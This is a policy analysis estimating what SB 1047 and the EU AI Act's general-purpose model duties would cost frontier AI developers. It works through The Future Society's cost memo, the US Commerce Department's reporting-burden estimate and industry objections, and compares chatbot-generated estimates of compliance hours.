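# What California's SB 1047 and the EU's rules for general-purpose AI would cost developers, compared with frontier training budgets

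## What the two laws required and how compliance cost is counted

California's Senate Bill 1047 and the European Union's AI Act were both written to make companies that build the largest AI models test them for dangerous capabilities, guard them against theft, keep records and report serious incidents. The California legislature passed State Senator Scott Wiener's bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. The EU Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models, the broad kind that runs chatbots and coding assistants, have applied since August 2025. Developers and trade groups opposed both as too burdensome.

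A company that calls a law "too burdensome" may be objecting to the cost of compliance. Legislators can lower that cost by cutting a report, simplifying an audit or paying for the testing themselves, and this should win over a company that objected only to the cost. But a company may also object because it fears lawsuits or a late product launch, or because it thinks a state should not regulate AI models at all. Cheaper compliance would not change that company's position. So it matters how much compliance would have cost, and whether the amount was large enough to explain the opposition.

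### SB 1047

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied only to developers of a "covered model", meaning one that took more than 10^26 operations to train, at a computing cost above $100 million. An operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step by a computer, and the total measures a model's scale. The developer had to assess the cost reasonably, using average cloud prices at the start of training. The two thresholds coincide when computing costs one dollar per 10^18 operations. At any lower price, a developer could pass 10^26 operations and still fall outside the bill because the computing cost was not above $100 million.

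A company would also have counted as a developer if it fine-tuned someone else's covered model (trained it further on new data) using at least 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million of computing. From 2027, a state agency would have reset the operation thresholds every year, while the dollar thresholds would have risen only with inflation.

The developer had to do much of the work before training began. It had to protect the model against theft and misuse, including by skilled and well-funded attackers, and be able to promptly shut down the training run and every copy of the model it controlled. It also had to write a safety and security protocol detailed enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. The protocol had to describe the tests for whether the model could cause a "critical harm", the conditions for a shutdown and how the protocol itself could be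 amended. Critical harm meant mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from conduct by a model under little human oversight that would be a crime if a person did it; and other harms as grave. Senior staff had to take responsibility for the protocol. The developer had to publish a redacted copy, send one to the state Attorney General and review the protocol each year.

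SB 1047 required a developer to assess, before releasing a model, whether it was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. The developer also had to record its tests in enough detail for third parties to repeat them, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. The bill barred release if an unreasonable risk remained.

Other duties continued for as long as the model stayed in use. From January 2026, the developer had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the audit report. Each year the chief technology officer, or someone more senior, had to sign a statement of compliance for the Attorney General. The first statement was due within 30 days of a model's release. The developer had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of the model's weights (the numbers set in training that determine its output) or a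 model acting on its own without a user's request. The developer could not silence or punish an employee who went to the authorities, and it had to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who had used it.

The bill placed separate duties on operators of large computing clusters used to train models. It counted a cluster as large if it could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second, fast enough to perform 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days. When a customer rented enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to identify the customer, assess whether the customer meant to train one, keep records for seven years and be able to cut the customer off. Cloud companies would have borne these costs, and a company such as Google, which both trains models and rents out computing, would have borne the developers' costs as well.

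Any estimate of SB 1047's cost has to match the right version of the bill, which changed noticeably over the summer of 2024. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), a staff analysis for a hearing on 18 June, describes a version that would have created a Frontier Model Division to oversee developers and charge them fees to cover its costs. Developers selling access to a model would have had to publish a uniform price schedule, and certification by an accredited auditor would have become compulsory only in 2028. By late August the bill had dropped the division, its fees and the price schedule, and had moved the yearly audit forward to 2026. It had also softened the central standard from "reasonable assurance" that a model posed no unreasonable risk to "reasonable care" to avoid one. An estimate from the spring or early summer therefore includes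 some duties that were later dropped and may leave out two years of audits.

The Assembly passed the final text on 28 August and the Senate on 29 August. The governor vetoed it on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill selected models by size and expense, regardless of their use, so it would apply strict standards to a large model's most basic functions while leaving out smaller and possibly more dangerous models. He did not cite compliance cost as a reason or give a dollar figure, and he agreed that developers should have to adopt safety protocols. The message is evidence of the governor's reasons, but only weak evidence of the developers' reasons.

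### The EU duties

The AI Act sorts general-purpose models into two tiers. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) place a model in the lower tier, as a rule of thumb, if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text, speech, or images or video from text. The upper tier is for models with systemic risk, meaning those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, as it stood in July 2026, the Act presumes a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. That is a tenth of California's threshold, and the EU sets no minimum training cost. The Commission can also designate a smaller model if its impact is equivalent. According to a European Commission question-and-answer page, "a handful" of companies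 develop systemic-risk models.

The duties fall on the "provider", the company that puts a model on the EU market under its own name, wherever it is based. Every provider has four, set out in the European Commission's *Article 53*:

- technical documentation of the model, covering its training, testing and evaluation results, for the authorities to see on request;
- a second set of documents for companies that build the model into their own products;
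- a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respect for rights holders who have opted out of having their work mined for data;
- a public summary of the content used in training.

Providers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two obligations, unless the model is in the upper tier. A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU.

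*Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) adds duties for the upper tier that are much closer to those in SB 1047. Providers must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents "without undue delay", and keep the model and its physical infrastructure secure. Providers may show compliance by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary document from 2025, or by other means.

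The provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed or will pass 10^25 operations. The guidelines allow a 30% error in the count and exclude computing spent purely on evaluations or adversarial testing, so extra testing does not push a model into the upper tier.

Both laws cover testing, mitigation, incident reports, security and documentation. SB 1047 would also have required a yearly outside audit, a shutdown capability, a whistleblower channel and checks on cloud customers, none of which are in Articles 53 and 55 of the EU's AI Act. Only the EU rules require a copyright policy and a training-data summary.

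The EU duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) confirms that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to models, order corrective measures and impose fines. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. During the year without fines, the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains, its AI Office would treat companies that followed the Code but fell short on some commitments as acting in good faith. A developer's spending in that year may therefore understate the cost of full compliance.

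No developer ever paid to comply with SB 1047, so every figure for its cost is a forecast.

### Direct, incremental and indirect cost

People who argue about the cost of these laws often mean different things by it. Direct compliance cost is the money and staff time a developer spends on meeting a law's requirements, such as testing, documentation, audits, reports and security. Incremental cost is the part of this that the developer would not have spent without the law. Indirect cost covers other losses the law may cause, such as penalties, lawsuits, delayed releases, legal uncertainty or relocation.

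A hypothetical company releases one large model a year under a hypothetical law. It spends $6 million on testing and documenting the model, $2 million on security, $1 million on an outside auditor and $1 million on compliance staff, for a direct cost of $10 million. Without the law, it would still have spent $5 million on testing and documentation to avoid selling a dangerous product, and $2 million on security to keep rivals from stealing its work, so the incremental cost is $3 million. The pre-release assessment also delays the launch by a month, and the company loses $20 million in sales, an indirect cost. People could truthfully report the law's cost as $3 million, $10 million or $23 million, depending on whether they count the incremental cost, the direct cost, or the incremental and indirect costs together.

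Direct cost is the easiest of the three to estimate because an analyst can price each duty separately. Analysts usually measure staff time in burden hours, the hours a rule is expected to take, or in full-time equivalents, each equal to the work of one full-time employee. They then multiply that time by pay and overheads and add outside fees to get a total in dollars.

Incremental cost is harder to estimate because it depends on what the developer would have done without the law, which cannot be observed. In June 2024, California committee staff called the bill's duties "not onerous", partly because the risk assessments broadly matched procedures that developers "already claim to implement". If those claims were true, much of the direct cost was not incremental. The staff did not check the claims and gave no figure for either direct or incremental cost.

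The baseline also depends on other laws. When the California legislature passed SB 1047, the EU Act had been in force for four weeks, and any developer planning to sell a top-tier model in Europe already had to prepare for evaluations, incident reports and security duties. That developer would soon have had to pay a good part of SB 1047's direct cost anyway, so adding the full costs of both laws would count the shared work twice.

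### Costs per model and costs per year

Developers pay some of these costs for each model and others once a year, regardless of how many models they have. Under the Commission's guidelines, an EU provider must draw up documentation and a training summary for each model and assess its risks throughout its life, but can use the same copyright policy and some of the same risk mitigations for all its models. SB 1047 is less clear. It required a protocol before the training of a covered model, but defined protocols as managing the risks of "covered models" in the plural, which suggests that one protocol could have covered several. The table follows that reading.

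| When the cost falls | SB 1047 | EU AI Act, upper tier |
|---|---|---|
| For each model | Pre-release risk assessment, test records, safeguards, first compliance statement | Notification, documentation, training-data summary, evaluation and risk assessment |
| For the company, once or every year | Protocol and its yearly review, outside audit, yearly compliance statement, whistleblower channel | Copyright policy, EU representative, some risk mitigations |
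| For each incident | Report within 72 hours | Report without undue delay |

Security is not in the table because it belongs partly in each of the first two rows. A company protects its data centres once, but may need extra protection for a particular model.

In the invented company, the $6 million for testing and documentation recurs with each model, and the other $4 million does not. Training two models in the same year would bring the direct cost to $16 million, or $8 million per model, and training three would bring it to $22 million, a little over $7 million per model. Treating the first year's $10 million as a price per model would overstate the cost of three models as $30 million. Comparing a company's whole yearly cost with the budget of a single training run also makes the law look more expensive than it is for any developer that trains several models a year. The like-for-like comparisons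 are cost per model against the cost of training that model, and yearly cost against a year's spending.

### When a cost is decisive

A cost is decisive if the developer would not have opposed the law without it, all else being equal. For compliance work, the relevant amount is the incremental cost, because the developer would have paid for the rest anyway.

The size of the compliance cost does not by itself show whether it led a developer to oppose the law. A small cost could turn a nearly neutral developer against the law, and a large one could make no difference to a developer that would have opposed it anyway. Still, the smaller the cost is relative to a developer's other spending, the fewer developers it could plausibly have turned. Some developers may also have had two objections, such as the expense and the fear of lawsuits, each strong enough by itself to make them oppose the law.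 Neither objection was then decisive, because a cheaper law would still have left the fear of lawsuits and would not have won the developer over.

Nobody made such an offer, so the evidence has to be indirect. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic and Elon Musk, whose company xAI trains large models, cautiously supported it, as Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported. The bill would have imposed the same duties on any of them that trained a covered model, so this split is weak evidence against direct cost as the explanation for the opposition. It is weak because a company that already had a written protocol and a testing team would have faced a smaller added cost than one starting from nothing.

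The California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 1047, but hardly any of its members would ever spend $100 million on computing to train a model. The rest had no direct compliance cost. If cost was a reason for their opposition, it was an indirect cost, such as the fear that developers would raise prices or withhold models that members wanted to use.

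## The view that direct costs are negligible

The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy, makes the most detailed argument that these laws would have added very little to a developer's spending. Its 2023 memo, *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis*, estimates the cost of compliance at 0.07% to 1.34% of the total investment in a model and calls it negligible.

The Future Society published the memo in December 2023, shortly before the European Parliament, the Commission and the member states' governments held their last negotiations over the AI Act. For models trained with 10^24 operations, the organisation recommended binding requirements tougher than any then under negotiation, and it had "great confidence" that these would not hinder innovation. A low cost estimate helped that argument, so its method is worth checking. But the organisation also made several choices that raised the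 estimate, and it priced the most demanding draft available.

### The draft behind the estimate

That draft was Article 28b of the text that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023, and it never became law in that form. It applied to all providers of "foundation models", roughly what the Act now calls general-purpose models, whatever the model's size and even if it was open source. It required providers to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, and to involve independent experts in evaluating the model. They also had to check the training data for bias, log energy use, write technical documentation, register the model in an EU database and run a quality management system, meaning internal procedures for complying with the rules. Providers of models that generate text or images had further duties on unlawful content and copyrighted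 training data.

The Future Society treated Article 28b as an upper bound on what the AI Act could require of these models. That was reasonable in December 2023, when some rival proposals relied on self-regulation. Article 28b is a less reliable upper bound on the enacted Act, which requires serious-incident reporting and a copyright policy that are missing from the article as the memo reprints it. On the other hand, Articles 53 and 55 of the enacted Act do not require a quality management system or an outside evaluator, which together make up just over half of the memo's total for the largest models.

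Companies need staff on call to report incidents. The DeepLearning.AI article *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* reports that the Code of Practice gives a company two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a cybersecurity breach. The Code gives no cost estimate for any of its commitments, stating only that assessing and mitigating systemic risks "merits significant investment of time and resources".

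The Future Society also priced only part of Article 28b. It estimated the cost of internal and external evaluations, documentation and quality management, but not of data checks, energy logging, registration or cybersecurity. It left these out because it wanted to count only new costs, and it thought developers already did much of this work or would save money by doing it, as with energy-efficient hardware. In this report's terms, it estimated part of the incremental cost and did not try to estimate the direct cost.

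### How The Future Society built the figure

The first component is a team of five full-time equivalents who spend three months evaluating the model. Three are operations and legal staff paid €200,000 a year, and two are research scientists or professional red teamers (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses) paid €424,906. The Future Society took the second salary from an Anthropic job advertisement, the highest-paying one it could find. Three months' pay for the five comes to about €362,500, the Future Society's figure for a model trained with 10^24 operations.

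Larger models are harder to evaluate, so The Future Society added a third to the evaluation time for every tenfold increase in training compute. The team needs four months for a model trained with 10^25 operations and 5.33 months for one trained with 10^26, and the team costs €644,042 for the larger model. The Future Society described this rule as consistent with observed practice but gave no data to support it.

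The second component is an outside evaluation, and it has more parts:

- The outside experts charge $3,000 a day and work ten days a month. A normal evaluation lasts one month. A stringent one, which the memo assumes for models at 10^26 operations, lasts three.
- The developer assigns 1.5 full-time equivalents to help them, one at the lower salary and half of one at the higher.
- The evaluating organisation charges a flat €30,000 for everything else.
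- Some models fail and need a second evaluation, which they always pass. The chance of failure is 10% at 10^24 operations, 50% at 10^25 and 90% at 10^26.

At 10^26 operations, the experts work thirty days for $90,000, or about €82,800. The developer's own staff cost about €103,100 over the three months, and the flat fee brings the cost of one evaluation to about €215,900. With a 90% chance of a repeat, the developer's expected cost is 1.9 times that, or €410,201.

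There was no real market for such evaluations in 2023. Academics and non-profits did most of them, often at prices that a commercial evaluator would not have offered. So The Future Society based the flat fee on safety certification in other industries. Its five examples ranged from €4,500 for low-voltage equipment to €55,000 for construction products and averaged about €25,600, a little below the fee it chose. An AI model may be harder to certify than these products, but even a fee ten times as high would add only about €0.5 million to the total at 10^26 operations.

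The third component is a flat €360,000, of which €30,000 is for technical documentation and €330,000 for the quality management system. These amounts come from the European Commission's 2021 estimates for "high-risk" AI systems, a different category in the Act. The Future Society argued that general-purpose models are more complicated to document but that Article 28b required less detail, and that the two differences roughly cancelled out.

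For a model of 10^26 operations, the three components add up as follows:

€644,042 + €410,201 + €360,000 = €1,414,243

To turn this into a percentage, The Future Society estimated the investment in GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and scaled it. It assumed that OpenAI had bought 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips at $12,500 each, for about €289 million. Taking 70% of the $400 million or more that OpenAI reportedly spent on computing and data in 2022 gave a similar figure, as a check. Networking and other hardware added €124 million, and energy added a little under €2 million. Labour added €41 million, half of OpenAI's reported staff costs for 2022. The total was about €457 million.

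Hardware and energy costs rise in proportion to the computing used, while labour stays at €41 million for a model of any size. At 10^26 operations the investment reaches €1.99 billion, and €1.41 million is 0.07% of that. The memo's estimate for this scale was a projection, because no model had yet used that much computing.

| Training compute (operations) | Investment | Internal evaluation | Outside evaluation | Documents and quality management | Total compliance cost | Share |
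|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €61 million | €362,500 | €101,162 | €360,000 | €823,662 | 1.36% |
| 10^25 | €234 million | €483,333 | €137,948 | €360,000 | €981,281 | 0.42% |
| GPT-4, 2.15 × 10^25 | €457 million | €507,500 | €160,939 | €360,000 | €1,028,439 | 0.23% |
| 10^26 | €1,993 million | €644,042 | €410,201 | €360,000 | €1,414,243 | 0.07% |

The Future Society printed 1.34% in the first row and 0.22% in the third. Both are slightly lower than the values calculated from its own components, but the difference does not matter.

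Between the first row and the last, computing rises a hundredfold, investment rises 33-fold and compliance cost rises only 1.7-fold. Compliance shrinks as a share of investment because the memo treats it as a job for a small team whose work grows slowly with the size of the model. This assumption matters most. If compliance cost had grown in proportion to investment, the share would have stayed at 1.36%, and compliance for a model of 10^26 operations would have cost about €27 million. Safety work seems unlikely to grow quite that fast, since a model that cost ten times as much does not need ten times as many documents. But the rule that evaluation takes a third longer for every tenfold rise in computing is a guess made before anyone had evaluated a model of 10^26 operations.

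The top row is also the least relevant to the two laws, because a model trained with 10^24 operations falls below the EU's upper tier, which starts at 10^25, and far below SB 1047's threshold. OpenAI's €41 million payroll makes up two-thirds of the investment in that row. For a company with a quarter of that payroll, direct costs would be 2.8% of investment. In the memo, the share is 0.42% for models at the EU threshold and 0.07% for models at SB 1047's.

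### What would raise or lower the figure

The Future Society called its method "back-of-the-envelope" and its memo a working document, and noted that no technical standards yet existed for Article 28b. The individual numbers could easily be wrong, so it is more useful to ask how wrong they would have to be to change the conclusion.

The memo covers each model only once, but SB 1047 would have required an outside audit every year, and a model can stay on sale for several years. Three yearly audits would add about €650,000 if each cost as much as the memo's figure for one stringent evaluation.

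The staff costs include only salaries, not benefits, company shares or office space. If these doubled the cost of each employee, the total would rise by about €840,000.

Evaluations also use computing. The Future Society counted the full price of the chips as a cost of the training run, so under its method the developer already owns the chips and pays only for electricity when it evaluates the model on them. But chips running evaluations cannot train the next model. If evaluations used a thousandth as much computing as the training run, and the developer valued the chips' time at the same rate, they would cost about €1.9 million, more than all the costs in the memo combined.

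The memo assigns no cost to work that developers already did. The Future Society assumed that every affected company had a red-teaming system and would add five evaluators to it. A company without such a system would have to build one. Ten people working all year, paid in the same proportions as the memo's five, would cost €2.9 million, €2.3 million more than the memo's team.

The memo's largest gap is that it has no line item for security, though both laws include security duties. The cost depends heavily on how good a company's security already is, and a developer with several models could spread most of it across them.

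Other assumptions make the estimate too high, at least for some companies. The enacted EU law has no general duty to run a quality management system for these models, and leaving out that system lowers the estimate by €330,000. SB 1047 did not mention one either, though its safety protocol, with senior staff answerable for it, would have involved some of the same work. A developer whose model passes its first outside evaluation saves about €190,000. The Future Society used San Francisco salaries as a conservative assumption because they are two or three times as high as European ones. Paying staff half as much would save about €420,000, but this would not have applied to the American companies that dominated the debate over SB 1047, whose staff earn San Francisco salaries.

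| Change to the estimate at 10^26 operations | Effect on the total of €1.41 million |
|---|---|
| Outside audits for three years | + €0.65 million |
| Benefits, shares and overheads double staff costs | + €0.84 million |
| Evaluation computing equal to 0.1% of training | + €1.94 million |
| Ten testers all year, for a company with no team | + €2.26 million |
| Security upgrades | Up, by an unknown amount |
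| No quality management system | − €0.33 million |
| First outside evaluation succeeds | − €0.19 million |
| Staff at half San Francisco pay | − €0.42 million |

The sizes of the increases are illustrative, and a developer could replace them with its own. Together, the four increases with a price bring the total to €7.1 million, which is five times the memo's figure but still only 0.36% of €1.99 billion. The three reductions together would bring the cost down to about €0.5 million. So the memo could be badly wrong about the amount in euros and the share would still be well below 1%, as long as €1.99 billion is the right number to divide by.

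That is doubtful, because the €1.99 billion is mostly the cost of buying hardware. It counts the full price of the chips against one model, although they will go on to train others. The Future Society defended this by arguing that capital was the real bottleneck for developers, and that leading developers bought their own chips because cloud companies often lacked clusters large enough for the biggest training runs. It also argued that compliance was an investment, since it improved a company's reputation and access to business customers, and that the calculation had ignored the lasting value of both the chips and the compliance work.

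The last argument is weak, because a company can reuse its chips for the next model or sell them, while most of the work of evaluating one model is of little use for the next. The quality management system does last, but it is only a quarter of the total. The argument about capital is better, because a company that cannot raise the money for the chips cannot train the model at all. But that argument is about whether compliance makes it harder to start building large models. For how much compliance adds to the cost of a model, the right comparison is the amortised training cost, which includes only the part of the hardware's value that the training run uses up.

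If the developer uses the chips for four runs of the same size, the hardware cost of each run falls to a quarter, and the total investment per model falls from €1.99 billion to about €536 million. The memo's €1.41 million is then 0.26% of the investment, nearly four times the published share. The larger compliance total falls slightly, to €5.6 million, because computing for evaluations also becomes cheaper, but its share rises to about 1%.

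Security costs matter much more if the cost of the chips is spread over several training runs. On the memo's original figures, a developer could spend another €18.5 million per model on security before compliance reached 1% of the investment. With the chips spread over four runs, another €3.9 million would be enough. Whether compliance is negligible therefore depends mostly on how many models share the chips and how much security a developer would have bought only because of the law, neither of which the memo reports.

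The memo also leaves out the indirect cost of delay. It assumes that a model trained with 10^26 operations has a 90% chance of failing its first outside evaluation and needing a second, which takes another three months. The Future Society counted the fees and salaries for those months, but not the sales a developer would lose if it had to wait.

### Numbers from SB 1047's supporters

The memo does not cover SB 1047, which Senator Wiener introduced two months later. Wiener and the bill's co-sponsors do not seem to have published a similar estimate, though one would have helped them answer opponents who kept calling the bill burdensome. The campaign website's question-and-answer page, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, said Wiener was working with developers to keep the tests "minimally burdensome", but gave no estimate of the cost in dollars or as a percentage. Wiener (2024), in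 *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, an open letter to a startup accelerator and a venture capital firm that opposed the bill, called it "light touch". He argued, much as committee staff had in June, that the large laboratories had already publicly committed to the testing, but this does not establish how much the rest of the work would have cost.

Opponents were no more specific at a state Senate committee hearing on 23 April 2024. In CalMatters' transcript, *Senate Standing Committee on Governmental Organization* (2024), a California Chamber of Commerce representative listed "the cost of compliance" among the things that would discourage innovation but gave no figure. Wiener and two of the bill's co-sponsors, Economic Security California Action and the youth group Encode Justice, gave none either. Wiener mentioned that Imbue, a startup he said would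 be subject to the bill, had written in unqualified support of it.

Among companies that expected to pay, Anthropic came closest to giving an estimate. It wrote to Governor Newsom on 21 August 2024 that the amended bill "likely presents a feasible compliance burden for companies like ours", according to IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*. A feasible burden is not necessarily small, and "companies like ours" excludes developers that had done less of the necessary work. Still, Anthropic had a financial interest in avoiding unnecessary costs, so its judgement that the costs were bearable is better evidence than a bill sponsor's.

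Some supporters pointed to the size of the companies instead. *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that a developer with over $100 million to spend on computing could not plausibly claim to be too small to comply. This is a good reply to the concern that the bill would bankrupt startups, but not to a company that could afford the work and still did not want to pay for it.

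*Thoughts on SB 1047*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that broadly favoured the bill, suggested that complying with it probably became more expensive during the legislative process. An early version had a "limited duty exemption" for developers who could show that a model lacked hazardous capabilities. They filed their reasoning with the state and were then free of the bill's other requirements. A developer could claim the exemption before training if its model would be weaker than one that already had it, so perhaps only three or so companies at the frontier would have had to make the full case, and the rest could have relied on their work. A later addition to the post said that removing the exemption probably made compliance "notably more expensive while not improving safety". It also predicted substantially higher costs for developers behind the frontier, but gave no figure. If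 this was right, the cost per model under the final bill would have depended less on how dangerous the model was, and a company that trained a large but unremarkable model would have paid for many of the same documents and audits as the leaders.

The supporters' only cost estimate is for the yearly audit. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the amended bill in August 2024 and thought that companies should be doing most of the required work anyway. He considered the audit the first requirement that could reasonably be accused of adding otherwise unnecessary costs. To estimate its price, he posted a question on the prediction site Manifold, where traders gave an 81% chance that an audit would be available for less than $500,000 if the bill became law. He thought the true chance was higher, and concluded that audits were highly unlikely to cost more than 1% of the price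 of the computing used to train a model.

The evidence for this is thin. Mowshowitz admitted that very few people had traded in the market and that audits were not his area of expertise. The question was also whether any audit would be available for less than $500,000, not what a typical developer would pay. Developers could have chosen their own auditor, which would have helped to keep prices down. But the state would also have written rules for auditors to prevent a race to the bottom, as Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, another co-sponsor, said on The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *Final Analysis on CA's AI Bill SB 1047*. Such rules would probably have made the cheapest audits more expensive.

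His 1% figure is also too low for the smallest covered models if an audit costs as much as $500,000. Training such a model takes just over $100 million of computing, so two yearly audits would cost about 1% of that, and three about 1.5%. The Future Society's €1.41 million, about $1.5 million, would be a similar share. Three audits would stay within 1% only if each cost less than about $333,000 or the computing cost at least $150 million. A developer with several covered models would have paid a smaller share if one audit could cover them all. With three of these smallest models on sale for three years, it would have paid $1.5 million in total, or about 0.5% of their combined computing cost.

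## The view that published estimates are too low

Critics of AI regulation distrust estimates like these partly because of who makes them. The Future Society wanted stricter rules, and a government department has a reason to understate the paperwork its own rule requires. The critics' best argument is that an outsider can guess how long it takes to fill in a report, but may miss the time it takes to collect the contents from a dozen teams, have lawyers check them and start again the next quarter. In September 2024, the US Commerce Department gave critics an estimate to dispute when it proposed a reporting rule for much the same developers as SB 1047.

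### The Commerce Department's 333 hours

The department's Bureau of Industry and Security published the proposal in the US Federal Register (2024). A company would have had to notify the bureau every quarter if it was training a model with more than 10^26 operations or planned to within six months. The same rule applied to computing clusters above 10^20 operations per second. Both thresholds match SB 1047's, but the proposal set no minimum training cost. The bureau would then have sent questions about the company's training plans, who held the model's weights, how the company protected them and what its red-team tests had found. The company would have had 30 days to answer, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify one. Once it had no more such activity to report, it would have had to confirm this for seven more quarters.

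The rule covered only reporting, a small part of what SB 1047 would have required. It did not require any company to run tests, hire an auditor or hold back a model.

The bureau estimated that the survey would take all new respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year, and that between zero and 15 companies, all of them "well-resourced", exceeded the thresholds. If 15 companies responded, each would spend an average of 333 hours a year, or 83 hours a quarter, which is about a week's work for two people. The bureau did not explain how it reached the total or convert it into dollars. At $100.61 an hour, the lawyers' wage that California's economists used to estimate the cost of some new privacy rules, 333 hours would cost about $33,500.

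Three trade groups objected on 11 October 2024, the last day for comments. CCIA (2024), which represents internet and computer companies, wrote that the estimate "vastly underestimates" the work, especially on a quarterly schedule. SIIA (2024), a software industry association with nearly 400 members, said its members had found such reporting "considerably more time-intensive than estimated". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) contains the most detailed objection. The Chamber surveyed its members and listed the people who would have to contribute: those who run the computing infrastructure, build the models, evaluate and red-team them, and forecast customers' demand for computing, plus the lawyers who support each group.

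That list is a good reason to think 333 hours was too low. If ten people each spend a day per quarter on a report, they use 320 hours a year before anyone drafts it. The Chamber also weakened its own case by misreading 333 hours as the most the bureau expected any company to spend. The figure comes from dividing a fixed total of 5,000 hours by the largest possible number of companies, so it is the smallest amount for each. With five companies, it would be 1,000 hours each.

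Yet none of the three groups gave its own estimate. Some of their members probably could have, because the bureau had sent leading developers a mandatory survey on the same subjects in January 2024 and those companies knew how long it had taken them. Without a figure, "vastly" could mean twice the estimate or twenty times. The three letters are also not independent of one another, since at most 15 companies were covered and the groups' evidence must have come from some of the same few. All three groups asked for less frequent reports, which a high burden would help to justify.

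ITIF, a think tank, added in its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024) that the rule could burden open-source projects most, because they often have no single owner. The concern about who would do the reporting is fair, though few such projects had access to 10^26 operations of computing.

The only figure in dollars came from Peko Wan of Pundi X. Will Rinehart's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025), an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, reports that she told a trade publication that companies could pay between $570,000 and $815,500 a year. Pundi X sells terminals that let shops accept cryptocurrency (Crowdfund Insider, *PundiX's Peko Wan Says Crypto Payments are Major Component of Digital Transactions*, 2024), so Wan was not speaking from experience of training frontier models. Rinehart does not say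 how Wan reached the range.

If the range is for one company, it is very high. At the lawyers' wage, $570,000 would pay for about 5,700 hours, more than the 5,000 the bureau expected from all 15 companies together. The range may instead be the cost for the whole industry, since the bureau's 5,000 hours would cost exactly $570,000 at $114 an hour and $815,500 at $163.10, both believable rates for professional staff. Each of the 15 companies would then pay between $38,000 and $54,000. This is only a guess from the arithmetic, but if it is right, Wan's figure is the official estimate converted to dollars and isn't evidence that the estimate is too low.

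Rinehart's better argument against the bureau's number is that agencies are generally bad at this kind of estimate. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, reviewed 200 paperwork estimates in 2018. It found that 76 of them did not convert hours into dollars, and that agencies often relied on their analysts' personal judgement. One agency had underestimated costs by as much as $270 million, but another had overestimated by more than 12 million hours, so the review is evidence that official estimates are unreliable, not that they are usually too low. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the Commerce rule in January 2025, before the department had finalized the rule, so no company had to follow the quarterly schedule.

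### Asking language models for the hours

Rinehart also estimated the burden using three AI chatbots, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. He told each to act as a compliance officer at a company subject to a given rule, and asked how many hours the company would need to comply in the first year and in each later year. He did this for the Commerce rule and for two California privacy rules, one on risk assessments and one on automated decisions, and compared the answers with the official figures.

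| First-year hours per company | Official estimate | ChatGPT | Claude and Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| California risk assessments | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 |
| California automated decisions | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–730 |
| Commerce reporting rule | 333 | 280 | Grok 380, Claude 1,140 |

Rinehart concluded that the models "consistently predicted much higher compliance costs" than the official sources. This fits Claude's and Grok's estimates for the California rules, but not the estimates for the Commerce rule, the only one of the three aimed at frontier developers. For that rule, ChatGPT's estimate was below the official figure and Grok's was 14% above it. Only Claude's was much higher, at more than three times the official figure.

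The result for later years is more consistent. California's economists assumed that after the first year the work would fall to 15% to 30% of its original size. For risk assessments that meant 18 to 36 hours a year, while ChatGPT estimated 40 to 150 and the other two 150 to 240. Critics are probably right that officials are too optimistic about later years, at least for frontier developers, because a company that releases a new model every year has to repeat the testing and documentation for each one.

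*Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, June 2025) applied a similar method to New York's RAISE Act, then a bill in committee. The bill resembled SB 1047 much more closely than the Commerce rule did. It covered models that cost $100 million or more to train, and its requirements included testing, outside audits, incident reports, yearly reviews of the safety protocol and five years of record-keeping. The chatbots' estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours for the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours for each year after that. These estimates are for the committee draft and may not apply to the act New York later passed.

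It is hard to know how reliable these estimates are. Rinehart took the idea from researchers who had used language models to simulate 1,052 real people. Those researchers interviewed the people first and then checked how well the simulations reproduced their attitudes. Rinehart had no company time sheets to check the estimates against, so nobody can tell whether Claude's 1,140 hours or ChatGPT's 280 is closer to the truth. The models' training data presumably included many complaints about compliance and many official estimates, and their answers may be little more than an average of the two.

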